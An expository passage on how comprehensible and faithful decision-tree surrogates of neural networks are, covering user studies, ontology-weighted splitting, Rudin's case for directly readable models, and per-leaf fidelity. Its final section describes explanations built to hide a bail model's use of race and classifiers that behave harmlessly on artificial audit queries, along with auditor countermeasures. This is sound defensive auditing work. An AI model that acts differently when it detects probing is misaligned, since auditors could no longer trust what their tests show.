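Size had an effect, but total size may be the wrong thing to measure. In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Rok Piltaver and colleagues collected answers to 98 questions from 69 people. Difficulty depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question. To classify one patient, a reader follows a single path, so a balanced tree with 31 internal nodes takes five tests, while a lopsided tree of the same size could take 31. Bologna and Hayashi cite a related argument by Alex Freitas that having few rules does not make a model comprehensible, and that the number of conditions behind each prediction matters more.

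The content of the tests may matter as well. Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues developed *TREPAN Reloaded* (2020) on the idea that people understand general concepts more easily than specialised ones. The algorithm uses an ontology, a formal map of how the concepts in a field relate to each other. It gives each feature an information content, IC, between 0 and 1, which is low for general concepts, and ranks splits by

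$$\text{Gain}' = (1-\text{IC})\times\text{Gain} .$$

A specialised feature with a gain of 0.30 and an information content of 0.8 scores 0.06. A general feature with a gain of 0.10 and an information content of 0.2 scores 0.08, so TREPAN Reloaded picks the general one. The chosen split may separate the network's classes less well, and the tree may need more nodes for the same fidelity.

In a user study by Confalonieri and colleagues, 63 people used trees about loans and heart disease to classify cases, and judged statements about the trees. The researchers recorded accuracy, time, confidence and how understandable people found each tree. Trees made with an ontology were more understandable than those from ordinary TREPAN. The researchers also scored each tree's complexity from its leaves and branches, but they based their method on the premise that such a score is incomplete.

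Node count is thus a useful warning sign for trees of the same kind, but a poor measure across kinds, because one of Craven's m-of-n nodes with 28 conditions counts the same as a test of age. All these studies also tested whether people could use the tree they were given. If the tree's fidelity to the network is low, a reader may answer every question about the tree correctly and still be wrong about the network.

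### Why not learn a readable model directly?

Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining opaque models at all in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A surrogate that always agreed with the model could replace it, but one that agrees 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and the person affected usually cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

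Vidal and Ferry explain why this could be common. Many different models often predict almost equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, and one of them may be simple. The results on the quintics also support Rudin's argument, since one well-chosen feature improved a directly learned tree nearly as much as the network's labels did.

A simple model of equal accuracy does not always exist or is not always easy to find. In many of the experiments by Craven, Dancey, and Arzamasov and colleagues, an extracted tree was more accurate than one learned directly from the data, though Craven and Dancey chose problems that favoured networks. If the extracted tree makes the decisions itself, Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations no longer applies, because there is no second model to misrepresent. Extraction is then a way of training a readable model, and experiments can test how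 it compares with the best direct alternative.

The complaint still applies when the network continues to make the decisions. It would help to report the fidelity of each leaf, which State and colleagues define as the estimated probability that the original model gives the leaf's prediction. A tree with 90% fidelity overall might send 80% of inputs to leaves with 97.5% fidelity and the rest to leaves with only 60%. Readers could trust the first group's explanations much more than the second's. A program can also query the network on each case and withhold the explanation if the tree and the network disagree. Even if they agree, they may give the same answer for different reasons.

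A surrogate with high fidelity may also lack the accuracy that made the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network closely, with an agreement score of 0.92, but predicted the true costs less accurately than the network did. An extracted tree could have the same problem, since the cases where the network improves on simpler models may be few and difficult.

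### Faithful trees that mislead

Someone could also use a faithful surrogate to conceal what a model does. In *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built explanations of a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. Some of the explanations replaced those features with correlated ones but still agreed closely with the model. People familiar with bail decisions were more willing to trust the model after seeing the misleading explanations. The explanations were sets of rules, but a tree can mislead in the same way.

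Suppose a network refuses bail to everyone in group A and grants it to everyone in group B. The groups are equally large, 95% of group A live in the north of a city, and 95% of group B live in the south. A tree with a single split on district has 95% fidelity without mentioning group. Given both features, CART would split on group and reach 100% fidelity. A dishonest analyst could leave group out, and an ordinary fidelity test would not reveal the omission, however many real cases it included.

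An auditor can guard against this with membership queries, by submitting pairs of inputs that differ only in group and checking whether the prediction changes. In this example it always does. Drawing group and district independently would also expose the tree, because its fidelity on those inputs would fall to 50%. Independent sampling gave misleading trees for ordinary loan applicants, but it is useful here because it breaks the correlation between group and district. Both tests require the network to take group as an input. If it uses only district, a tree that splits on district describes it correctly, and the auditor has to compare outcomes between groups to find the disparity.

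An operator can also try to defeat the queries. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly on inputs that looked artificial, so explanations based on those inputs did not reveal the discrimination. Auditors therefore need queries that are hard to distinguish from real cases, such as real records with only the protected feature changed. They also need to send these queries to the same system that makes the decisions.
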